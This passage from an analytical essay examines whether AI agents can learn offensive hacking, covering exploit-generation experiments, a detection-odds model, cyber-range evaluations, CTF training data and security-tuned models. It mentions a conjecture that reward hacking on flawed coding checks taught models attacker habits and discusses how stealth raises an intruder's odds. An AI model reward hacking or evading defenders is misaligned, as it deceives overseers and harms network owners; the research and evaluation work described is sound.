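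Human experts don't search the whole space either. Sean Heelan, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, considers exploit generation too complex to automate as a single problem, and Bratus and colleagues describe how people divide it up. Experts look for structures that let an input affect the program's internal state, reduce these to a few dependable operations, and combine the operations into an exploit. By 2011 the last two steps were already a well-understood craft. Mohan Pedhapati, in *How to Make AI Hack like a Human*, describes a CTF teammate who built a full exploit for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, in three days, despite starting without deep knowledge of the relevant part of V8. In Pedhapati's admittedly rough account, the teammate succeeded by reading the specifications, forming a compact mental model and testing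 where the real code might differ from it.

An AI system would likewise need good judgement about where to look, which AlphaZero's network provided in Go. The objection still has force because Go's rules are the same in every game, while judgement learned on V8 may not help with a printer driver.

Wittkotter's question matters more to defenders than to attackers, who need only one way in. Defenders want to know when they have finished, and the table version of Dullien's server shows that this is sometimes possible for a small program and a precisely defined attacker. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) proposed finding weird machines automatically, partly to prove programs unexploitable. Dullien expects that an attacker with enough preparation will usually succeed against complex software.

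### Why a perfect bug-finder is impossible

No AI system could settle the matter for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

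Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints a certain password. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

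Pedhapati cites the theorem as a hard limit on perfect security, even for a superintelligent AI, but it doesn't limit how far an AI could surpass human hackers. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for all programs. It would still allow a checker that was right about nearly all the software people use and answered "don't know" for the rest. People have no perfect method either. AlphaZero beat every opponent it met without ever working out perfect play in chess.

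Attackers also have an easier task than deciding whether a program is safe. If a breach is possible and a verifier can recognise it, running the program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find one. This search can never prove that no breach exists, but an attacker doesn't need that proof. Finally, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. For real ones, a complete check is possible in principle, but it might have to cover so many states that their number would be hundreds of thousands of digits long.

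### A breach depends on what people intended

Suppose visitors to a museum's website can see other people's photographs by changing a number in the web address. This is a breach if the museum promised to keep the photographs private, but a convenience if it meant them to be public. The code is the same in both cases, so running it cannot show whether there is a breach.

Security researchers have long accepted this point. Dullien writes that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what the flawless version would have done. In *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, Bratus and Shubina argue that exploits differ technically from normal programs only in producing computation the target's engineers did not anticipate. Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

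Schneier argued in 2021 that before an AI can start looking for hacks, somebody has to express the rules in a form that a computer can process, set a goal and provide feedback. This is easy for Go but much harder for tax law, where some rules are formulas and others need interpretation. It is harder still for ice hockey, where a player once gained an advantage by curving the blade of the stick. To invent that trick, an AI would have to understand players' bodies and the flight of the puck as well as the rule book. Schneier therefore called ambiguity "a near-term security defense against AI hacking", and expected financial systems to be among the first to suffer because computers can easily process their rules. Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking*, a shorter version of the argument, says the interesting targets are well specified and almost entirely digital.

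A reader who identified as a game developer agreed. Their studio used AI to find holes in the rules of its games, and the AI was very good at it. But the developer thought generalising from games to the real world was a mistake, the "Ludic Fallacy".

Ambiguity is an unreliable defence, though, because vague rules that make practice harder for a machine also leave more loopholes for anyone who understands them. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022) reports a talk in which Schneier said that even the best rules contain ambiguities and things their designers missed, and that people will exploit them.

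For software, Schneier's argument mostly supports the view that hacking can be practised in simulation. Programs are already digital, and many of their security rules are easy to state. For example, a program should never read memory that doesn't belong to it, and a visitor without a password should never see the payroll. Testers can hide a secret string and check whether the agent obtains it, as CTF organisers do. The objection holds where nobody has written the rule down, as with the museum's photographs, and verifiers for such flaws are much harder to build. But it has weakened since 2021, because language models can now read a museum's privacy policy along with its code and make a reasonable guess about what the museum intended, although such a guess is a poorer training signal than a crash.

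### Exercises reflect the people who build them

The people who build a training environment reuse flaws that somebody has already found, plant flaws of kinds they know about, and set the verifier to look for effects they can imagine. Collections of past flaws don't include types that nobody has noticed. A model might therefore learn the habits of the people who built the environment instead of learning to hack in general.

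Ruthenis argues in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that rewards from automatic checks add skills to AI models in an essentially manual way, and that these skills do not spread to other domains. This is a claim about AI training in general, not a finding about hacking. *End-to-end hacking with language models* reports that models did better on CTF challenges the more of the solution they had seen in training, from general knowledge of computers up to a published walkthrough of the same puzzle. Those models were from 2023 and were far weaker than today's.

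The hardware experiment by Tol and colleagues illustrates the problem better. Its agent found new attacks related to Spectre, but people had already discovered Spectre, and the team chose measurements that earlier research had linked to such attacks. They tested for leaks with an established way of timing the cache. Secrets can also escape through a chip's power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or sound, as Kocher and colleagues point out, but the agent would have earned no reward for a leak that occurred only in those ways. A team building the same environment in 2015 would have had little reason to reward work that the processor discards, because designers assumed that it had no effect on security.

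The best reply comes from the same experiment, which rewarded the agent for leaking bytes but didn't specify how. The agent found ways to do it that its builders had never considered. A crash detector leaves an agent just as free to find its own methods. So builders' habits limit which kinds of damage an agent learns to cause much more than how it causes them. Builders can also have agents practise on ordinary programs, whose flaws nobody chose.

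An agent with its builders' habits could still be dangerous. Pedhapati estimates that known types of flaw make up 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in real web applications. His company, Hacktron, sells AI tools that look mainly for such flaws, so he has an interest in the figure. But his estimate fits Ptacek's experience that the findings with the most impact tended to be boring.

### What each objection predicts

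Each objection predicts that agents will do well on some targets and badly on others. A single failure is weak evidence, because a better model may succeed a few months later. A better test is whether the gap between the two kinds of target narrows as agents get more practice. Rice's theorem predicts no such gap, since it applies to every program-checking method.

| Objection | What it predicts | What would count against it |
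|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows all the rules | Agents that practise only in simulators miss attacks that depend on hardware, while agents that practise on real machines find some | Both groups find such attacks about equally often |
| The attacker has to discover the moves | Practice on some programs helps little with unrelated ones, and success falls steeply as exploits need more steps | After practice, agents need far fewer attempts on unfamiliar programs, even for long exploits |
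| A breach depends on intentions | Agents improve much faster at exploiting memory errors than at finding broken permissions or business rules | Agents improve at both at a similar rate |
| Exercises reflect their builders | Agents find variations on the flaws they trained on and little else | Agents regularly find types of flaw that were absent from their training |

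## The case that it depends on the task: offline search and live networks

Sean Heelan divides hacking into separate tasks, whereas both positions so far treat it as one activity that machines either can or cannot practise. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), he argued that building exploits already depends mostly on how much computing an attacker can pay for. Breaking into a network and staying there may be different, because one wrong move can end the attempt.

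### Which tasks money can buy

Heelan calls a task industrialised when the number of tokens an organisation can use, rather than the number of hackers it employs, limits how much of the task it can do. For this to happen, an AI agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough judgement to explore new possibilities as it uses more tokens. The agent also needs a fast, accurate way to check its solutions without involving a person.

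Exploit development has both properties. The target runs on the attacker's own machine, and an exploit can be verified by checking whether it makes the program do something it normally cannot. For example, if a program normally cannot open a network connection, and a connection arrives after the agent runs its exploit, the exploit works.

Heelan adds a third property, that the agent can finish its search offline and use only the result on the real target. Getting in with an exploit, moving from machine to machine, keeping access and stealing data all lack this property, because part of the search has to take place in the victim's live network. He thinks his experiments provide less evidence about these tasks, but he would find it odd if AI could automate ordinary programming and system administration and not them.

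Heelan also suggests that outsiders can judge when AI is able to do these tasks by watching whether it can do site reliability engineering. Site reliability engineers keep a company's live systems running, and they too can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. If companies start selling agents that do this job unaided, the same models could probably work inside a victim's network. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job. An intruder's job is a little harder, because the intruder has neither the engineer's documentation nor permission to be there, but both jobs require caution, which exploit development hardly does.

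### The QuickJS experiment

Heelan's evidence comes from QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. An agent he built on Claude Opus 4.5 found a zero-day in it, so there was no published exploit to copy. He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit the flaw in six scenarios. The scenarios differed in which mitigations were active, what the agent could assume about the program's memory, and what the exploit had to achieve, such as writing a file or contacting the attacker's server.

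The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run for Opus 4.5, and most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest one combined several mitigations with a sandbox, and Heelan had also removed every QuickJS function for reaching files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the total was closer to $150. As the challenges got harder, spending more kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before the models reached their limit.

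Heelan cautions that QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. Heelan also notes that the exploits used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do, and didn't include a new, general way of breaking any of them, though each exploit combined the gaps in a new way.

The first caveat matters more for Heelan's argument. Success on a small program can't show whether a program ten times larger would cost ten times as much to exploit or would defeat the models on any budget. He therefore wants AI developers to use billions of tokens attacking targets such as the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits found, even if it is zero. The experiment also involved no training, so the results show what existing models can achieve through offline search but leave open whether an agent would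 get better by practising.

### Targets that remember

Wei and colleagues had made almost the same distinction in 2025, between stateful targets, which retain information about earlier attempts, and non-stateful ones, which an attacker can reset or copy. For example, a website that blocks visitors who send suspicious input is stateful. An attacker can test unlimited guesses against a stolen file of scrambled passwords, so the file counts as non-stateful.

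In their description of an attack, the agent gets k attempts, each from a fresh start, and in a stateful environment k = 1. This rules out repeated attempts and prompt refinement, the two methods that had helped their hacking agent most. The attacker can still prepare by training the model or improving the program that directs it, perhaps on an imitation of the target built from available information. On a live network, the attacker therefore loses the easiest gains and has to rely on skill.

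However, recording an attack doesn't by itself protect a network. A virtual copy of a company's network records everything that happens during an attempt, but the company can restore the copy before the next one. A forgotten server on the internet also records each intrusion, but this doesn't hinder the intruder if nobody reads the record. Unlimited search fails when the attacker has no copy to practise on and somebody is ready to act on what the target records.

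### What detection does to the odds

Suppose that at each step an intruder has a probability p of reaching the goal and a probability q of being noticed and thrown out. Otherwise nothing changes and the intruder takes another step. Let W be the chance of eventually winning. The intruder either wins at once or, with probability 1 − p − q, is back in the same position, so

W = p + (1 − p − q)W

and therefore

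W = p / (p + q)

If p is 1% and q is 5%, W is one sixth, or about 17%. With the same 1% chance per attempt and no risk of detection, 300 attempts gave the offline attacker a 95% chance of at least one working exploit. Patience doesn't help the intruder in the same way. The chance of having won within n steps is

W × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ]

which comes to 7.7% after ten steps and 15.9% after 50, and never exceeds 16.7%. The average attempt is over after about 17 steps.

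| Chance of success at each step (p) | Chance of detection at each step (q) | Chance of eventually winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 3% | 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |

Skill matters more under these conditions. An offline attacker whose chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 3% saves computing time, but could have reached a 95% overall chance anyway. For the intruder, the same improvement raises the maximum overall chance from 17% to 38%, which extra spending could not do. Stealth matters as much as skill, because this maximum depends only on the ratio of p to q. An intruder who becomes five times harder to notice gains as much as one who becomes five times more likely to succeed on each attempt.

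The last row shows why the two kinds of task are hard to keep apart. An attacker who knows what software the victim runs can develop the exploit on a private copy and arrive with one that works nine times out of ten. The exploit then comes mostly from offline search, even though the target is live. Offline search helps less with the rest of the intrusion, which depends on passwords, settings and neighbouring machines that the attacker has never seen. The risk of detection also accumulates over the stages of an intrusion. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, an intruder who keeps trying gets through one stage 91% of the time, but through ten stages in a row only 39% of the time.

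The calculation assumes p and q stay constant. In practice, an intruder learns about the network, which raises p, and staff who have seen one strange login look harder for the next, which raises q. The calculation also covers only one victim. A criminal willing to rob any of ten museums, with a 17% chance at each, has an 84% chance of robbing at least one if the museums don't warn one another. A spy who needs a particular ministry's files can't spread the risk across targets.

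Real values of q vary widely. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations to test their defences. The teams gained control of the central account systems at both. Security staff at one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, while staff at the other noticed nothing. Against an organisation like the second, q is close to zero, and an intruder can search almost as freely as on a private copy.

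### Simulated networks

If an intruder can't make up for a lack of skill during an attack, it has to learn beforehand, and it could do so on a simulated network. Microsoft built CyberBattleSim in 2021 to research this kind of training. The simulated attacker can exploit a flaw on a machine it already controls, attack another machine from there, or log in with passwords it has found. The simulated defender detects attacks with preset probabilities.

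Microsoft trained an attacker on a simulated network of four machines, and it also did very well on a network of ten. An attacker trained on the network of ten did very well on the network of four. This is evidence of transfer, but only between networks with the same structure. The simulator leaves out network traffic and real exploits, partly so that nobody can use an agent trained on such abstract moves directly against a real system.

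Simulators with preset detection probabilities lack much of what makes a live network difficult. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) argue in *CyGym* that preset probabilities leave out the attacker's choice between moving aggressively and staying hidden. In their simulator, the machines do ordinary work that creates network traffic, and the defender trains a detector on that traffic. Attacks create traffic too, so the chance of detection depends on what the attacker does. Scanning, cleaning and restoring machines also cost the defender money or interrupt work.

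CyGym represents zero-days as a difference in knowledge. If A is the set of all possible attacks and A_d contains those the defender knows about, the zero-days are the remainder:

A_z = A \ A_d

Both sides know how likely each possible zero-day is, but only the attacker knows which one it has. Once the attacker uses it, the defender learns about it and it moves into A_d, so the attacker has a reason to save it.

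Lanier and Vorobeychik then train both sides in a loop, a form of attacker-defender self-play:

1. Each side starts with a few simple strategies.
2. The program works out how often each side should use each of its strategies, given the other side's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new strategy for each side that does better against the opponent's current mixture.
4. The new strategies join the old ones, and the loop repeats.

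The aim is an approximate equilibrium, a pair of mixtures (σ_attacker, σ_defender) in which neither side could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. For each player i and every alternative strategy π_i,

U_i(σ_i, σ_other) ≥ U_i(π_i, σ_other) − ε

where U_i is that player's average score.

The test case imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has been breaking into American critical infrastructure since at least 2021. The network has ten devices and each game lasts 30 steps. The trained attacker did better than simpler attackers against the trained defender. But against a simple defender that scanned every week and reset everything every month, the trained attacker scored 840 points, while one that chose its moves at random scored 1,044. When the attackers also had a zero-day, the trained one scored 780 and the random one 539. An equilibrium strategy is a good response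 to the opponent it trained against, but a real company's security team may behave quite differently.

The experiments also suggest why q may be low in large organisations. As the simulated network grew, the defender scanned less often, because each scan carried the same penalty but covered a smaller share of the machines. The attacker compromised a larger share of the machines. When the penalty for defending was high enough, the defender stopped defending altogether.

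However, CyGym does not simulate exploit development. In the Volt Typhoon test, an attack always works on a machine with the matching flaw, and the zero-day comes from a list. An agent could learn there when to use a zero-day but not how to find one.

### From simulators to real machines

Agents trained in one simulator have trouble even in another simulator. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in a simulator named CyberWheel and moved it to others without retraining. The simulators differ in the information and moves available to the agent, so the researchers translated both into common stages of an attack. In NetSecGame, a simulator fairly similar to CyberWheel, the agent won 13.5% of games without translation and 47.4% with it. With the same translation, it won 99.1% in CyberWheel. Much of its skill was therefore specific to CyberWheel. The researchers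 then added a neural network that makes the two simulators' data look alike. The agent's win rate fell to 60.5% in CyberWheel and did not improve in NetSecGame, where it was 45.2%.

The added network made a much bigger difference in CyberBattleSim, which resembles CyberWheel less. The agent won all 20 games with it and none without it. These results still come from simulators. The researchers also compared the agent's choices with those of an agent on an emulated network, which runs real operating systems and services in virtual machines. The choices were similar, but the researchers did not report how often the transferred agent won there. Saika and colleagues regard transfer from simulators to real networks as an unsolved problem, because real software may be a different version from the one an exploit needs, services behave inconsistently, and an attacker may not learn at once whether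 an action worked.

Earlier tests on emulated networks gave more encouraging results, but the tests were easier. The agent in *NASimEmu* (2023) learned in simulation and then reached the sensitive data on a network of ten virtual machines in 17 steps, despite some failed connections. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) reported full transfer from simulator to emulated network. But the software had generated the simulator from that same emulated network, so the agent had practised on a close copy of its target, which an attacker rarely has. Researchers have started to add other activity to the test networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a defending agent that trains in simulation and then faces both attackers and harmless users on a virtual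 network. None of these experiments took place on a working organisation's network.

Language models avoid the translation problem because they can type the same commands as a person and read the same output. Researchers can therefore test them directly on emulated networks, called cyber ranges.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a series of these ranges. The best known of the early ones is The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. According to AISI, the range has about 20 machines in four sections and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

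Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts in spring 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

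A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Both models were nearly perfect on the institute's self-contained hacking tasks, including six that take an expert eight hours or more. So long intrusions were harder for them than long puzzles, even though nobody was trying to stop them. With 32 steps in a row, a small chance of getting stuck at each one is enough to make most attempts fail.

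By December 2026 that difficulty had largely gone. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed Windows networks, for the office, administration and research, and it follows many recommended practices, such as a dedicated computer for administrators and protective software on the machines. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a route for the attacker. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the secret that gives administrators control of the research machines.

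AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

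Besides trying known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own software, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on a different test. The average success rate on multi-stage operations, which require a model to recover from its own failures, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

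Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's caveats. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. So was a Windows protection for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip an intended stage and reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. It could be easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network, where cloud security tools would add obstacles but old machines and careless employees would add openings.

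The most important caveat for Heelan's argument is that the range had no security staff and no other person or AI system to respond to an intrusion, only protective software that ran automatically on the machines. If nothing can end the attempt, q is zero and p/(p + q) equals 1 for any p above zero. Any model that can find a route and has enough time should then get a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that finding a route was hard, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 can't show how often it would have succeeded against someone trying to remove it.

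Even a very small risk of detection with each command could matter over so long a run. If an intrusion took 1,000 commands, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting someone who then ended it, the intruder would go unnoticed only 37% of the time. But the models had no reason to avoid detection in Zero Energy, and might be harder to detect if they did.

### Where the line runs now

Heelan's distinction between offline search and live networks has become somewhat weaker since January 2026. Intrusion seemed hard to automate partly because it requires carrying out long plans in an unfamiliar network, which GPT-6.2 Astra can now do reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much of its searching inside the target, by experimenting on services it had never seen. Heelan had doubted that the models of the time were suited to this kind of search.

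His point about detection still stands, mainly because the published tests haven't challenged it. The institute says it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Running Zero Energy again with a competent security team would be informative. Heelan's line would no longer mean much for networks of that kind if GPT-6.2 Astra still won ten times out of 12, but it would be about where he drew it if the model won only twice.

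The line between offline and live tasks also differs slightly from the one his list suggests. Exploit development is not an offline task when the attacker can't get a copy of the software. Intrusion is close to offline search when the target organisation notices nothing, as happened at one of CISA's two organisations.

An agent can still practise intrusion. Developers can reset a range after every attempt, add a defender that ends the attempt when it notices something, and reduce the agent's reward for each alert it triggers. They can also install commercial detection software that many victims use. But they can't copy a particular victim's staff, who may ignore a hundred alerts and investigate the next one. An agent trained this way would learn how cautious it has to be against its practice defenders, so it would be too cautious or not cautious enough wherever real defenders behave differently.

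## The case that general programming skill is enough

If hacking is mostly programming, AI developers have little reason to build practice networks or invent security puzzles. Spotting the museum's missing length check takes the same skill as reviewing a colleague's code. Building an exploit means writing a program, running it, working out why it failed and trying again. On this view, a model that becomes an excellent and persistent programmer also becomes a good hacker, and spending money on self-play for security tasks adds little skill.

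### A forecast for 2030

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took this view in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. He measured how fast large language models were improving, extended the trend, and forecast that the models of 2030 would be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics. He had test scores to extrapolate from for programming but not for hacking, which he expected to "improve with general coding ability". He added that models could search large codebases more thoroughly than people. His only direct evidence on hacking was that people had already used ChatGPT to write exploits and malware.

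Steinhardt's forecast has held up well, except that progress came sooner than he expected. According to AISI, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Steinhardt also guessed that the models of 2030 would need human oversight every several hours, but GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for well over a day without help.

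However, the forecast can come true even if its explanation is wrong. Between 2023 and 2026, developers trained models on more of almost everything, and scores in both programming and hacking rose. Both scores would have risen whether practice at programming produces hacking skill or developers trained for the two separately.

### How Mythos Preview learned to write exploits

The best evidence for Steinhardt's explanation is Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly train" Claude Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues add that the same general improvements that made the model skilled at hacking also made it much better at patching vulnerabilities.

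Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at turning software flaws into working exploits. ExploitGym, a test by several universities, contains 898 flaws, since patched, in open-source programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that, with mitigations switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

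A tenfold jump may look too sudden to be a by-product of general progress, but it needn't be. Suppose an exploit takes 12 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, its chance of finishing is

0.70¹² ≈ 1.4%

and if it gets each step right 85% of the time, the chance is

0.85¹² ≈ 14%

A moderate gain in reliability, of the kind that would also help with ordinary programming, can therefore produce ten times as many exploits. The calculation shows that Anthropic's explanation is possible but doesn't prove it, because targeted practice could also have made each step more reliable.

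The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect security training. Anthropic could truthfully say the same of a model that had read thousands of published exploits and CTF solutions, or had fixed security bugs as part of its coding exercises. Commentators have dropped the qualification. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

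The blogger uberdavid suggests in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that ordinary coding practice may have taught the model to attack. Coding exercises often have flawed checks, which invite reward hacking. Training then reinforces the habit of looking for rules that a system fails to enforce, which is close to what a hacker does. No experiment supports this conjecture. If it is right, some of the "general" training was accidental security practice, which developers would remove by fixing the flawed checks.

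### What OpenAI trains its cyber models to do

OpenAI sells special models to security professionals, and its descriptions of them changed during 2026. In May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer security requests, and it warned that the model might not beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

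Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, followed the same approach in August. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that the new model completed 95% of a set of higher-risk requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 2%, even when OpenAI removed the guardrails around it for approved defenders. Sol could probably have done many of the tasks it declined. A test that counts refusals as failures could therefore make a permissive model look far more skilled than the general model it came from.

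These two releases fit the view that general skill is enough, since OpenAI took a strong general model and mostly changed what it was willing to do. The November release fits it less well. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" within the limits researchers set, and calls it a major leap in security research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI already had a general model that could find and exploit unknown flaws, and evidently still thought further security training was worthwhile.

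Neither company has published enough detail to settle how much this training matters. Outsiders don't know what share of the training tasks involved security, whether people or models wrote them, whether any of the training was self-play, or how the same model would have scored without the security tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists the data sources only as public internet material, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. That list doesn't show whether the training included security exercises or, if it did, how many.

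### Learning from other models' successes

Experiments on smaller models by academic and corporate researchers clearly show that security training can help. The most informative are in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 sandboxed CTF challenges from contests held between 2011 and 2025, drawn from an archive at Arizona State University. An expert can take up to an hour to prepare one challenge, because old puzzles need particular servers and software versions. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the set-up files instead, and 650 of the 658 challenges then started reliably in three separate checks.

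The training worked as follows:

1. Two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted the challenges several times, with up to 40 rounds of commands per attempt.
2. For 150 challenges, the researchers gave them hints from solutions that human players had published, after removing the flags.
3. They varied details such as file locations and port numbers between attempts, so that the models couldn't rely on them.
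4. They kept only the attempts that captured the flag, at most two per challenge, and deleted the hints from the records.
5. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining 486 records, which covered 274 challenges.

The hints and variations mattered because successes were scarce. Across six models, hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. With four attempts per challenge, varying the details raised the number Qwen3-Coder solved from 169 to 211.

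Zhuo and colleagues then tested the trained models on 323 tasks from InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench, the same three collections Wei and colleagues used in their $36 experiment. They removed three training challenges that overlapped with the tests. The average success rate in a single attempt rose from 13.3% to 18.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 20.1% to 25.7% for the 14-billion model, and from 22.0% to 31.9% for the 32-billion model.

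Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by the same lead researcher, generated sessions without running any challenges. A language model read published solutions and invented a session that might have led to each one, including both the player's commands and the computer's replies. No flag check could confirm that the commands would have worked. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model solved per attempt, as Zhuo and colleagues measured.

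| Model | InterCode CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF (192 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before security training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo (486 examples) | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero (9,464 examples) | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder, a teacher in CTF-Dojo | 70.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a teacher in CTF-Dojo | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
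| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

CTF-Dojo raised the number of tasks the largest model solved from about 71 to about 103. Half of the 32 extra tasks were puzzles for high school students.

The results also help explain why self-training did so little for Wei and colleagues, who had only 33 successful attempts to train on. In CTF-Dojo, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8% after training on 100 examples, slightly worse than with none, and improved only with more examples. Wei's agent also learned from its own successes, whereas the Qwen3 models learned from stronger models that had hints.

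Cyber-Zero's success counts against the view that practice is the important ingredient. Its models learned from invented sessions, yet they beat the CTF-Dojo models, which learned from real ones, at all three sizes. They needed about 19 times as many examples, so a real attempt with a verified flag seems to be more useful for training than an invented one. But much of what these models lacked was apparently knowledge that people had already written down, which a model can learn by reading.

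Neither project is self-play, because people wrote all the challenges in advance. In CTF-Dojo, the teacher models never solved 384 of the 658 challenges, so the student models had no examples from those. Zhuo and colleagues call the fixed, limited collection a weakness and reinforcement learning the natural next step.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

Two other projects from 2025 did use reinforcement learning. Random-crypto is a program that generates an unlimited supply of cryptography puzzles from templates. Each puzzle has a known answer, so solutions can be checked automatically. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that could write and run Python code, by rewarding it for correct answers. After training, the model solved 88% of new puzzles from the same generator at least once in eight attempts, up from 35% before.

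That is by far the largest gain in this group, but the model was still unreliable, since the most common of its eight answers was correct for only 41% of puzzles. The gain was also smaller, at 13 percentage points instead of 53, on cryptography problems from picoCTF, a student contest unrelated to the generator. The developers attributed the improvement mainly to more reliable use of Python and better code. By their account, the security puzzles had mainly taught a weak model to program, which today's strong models can already do.

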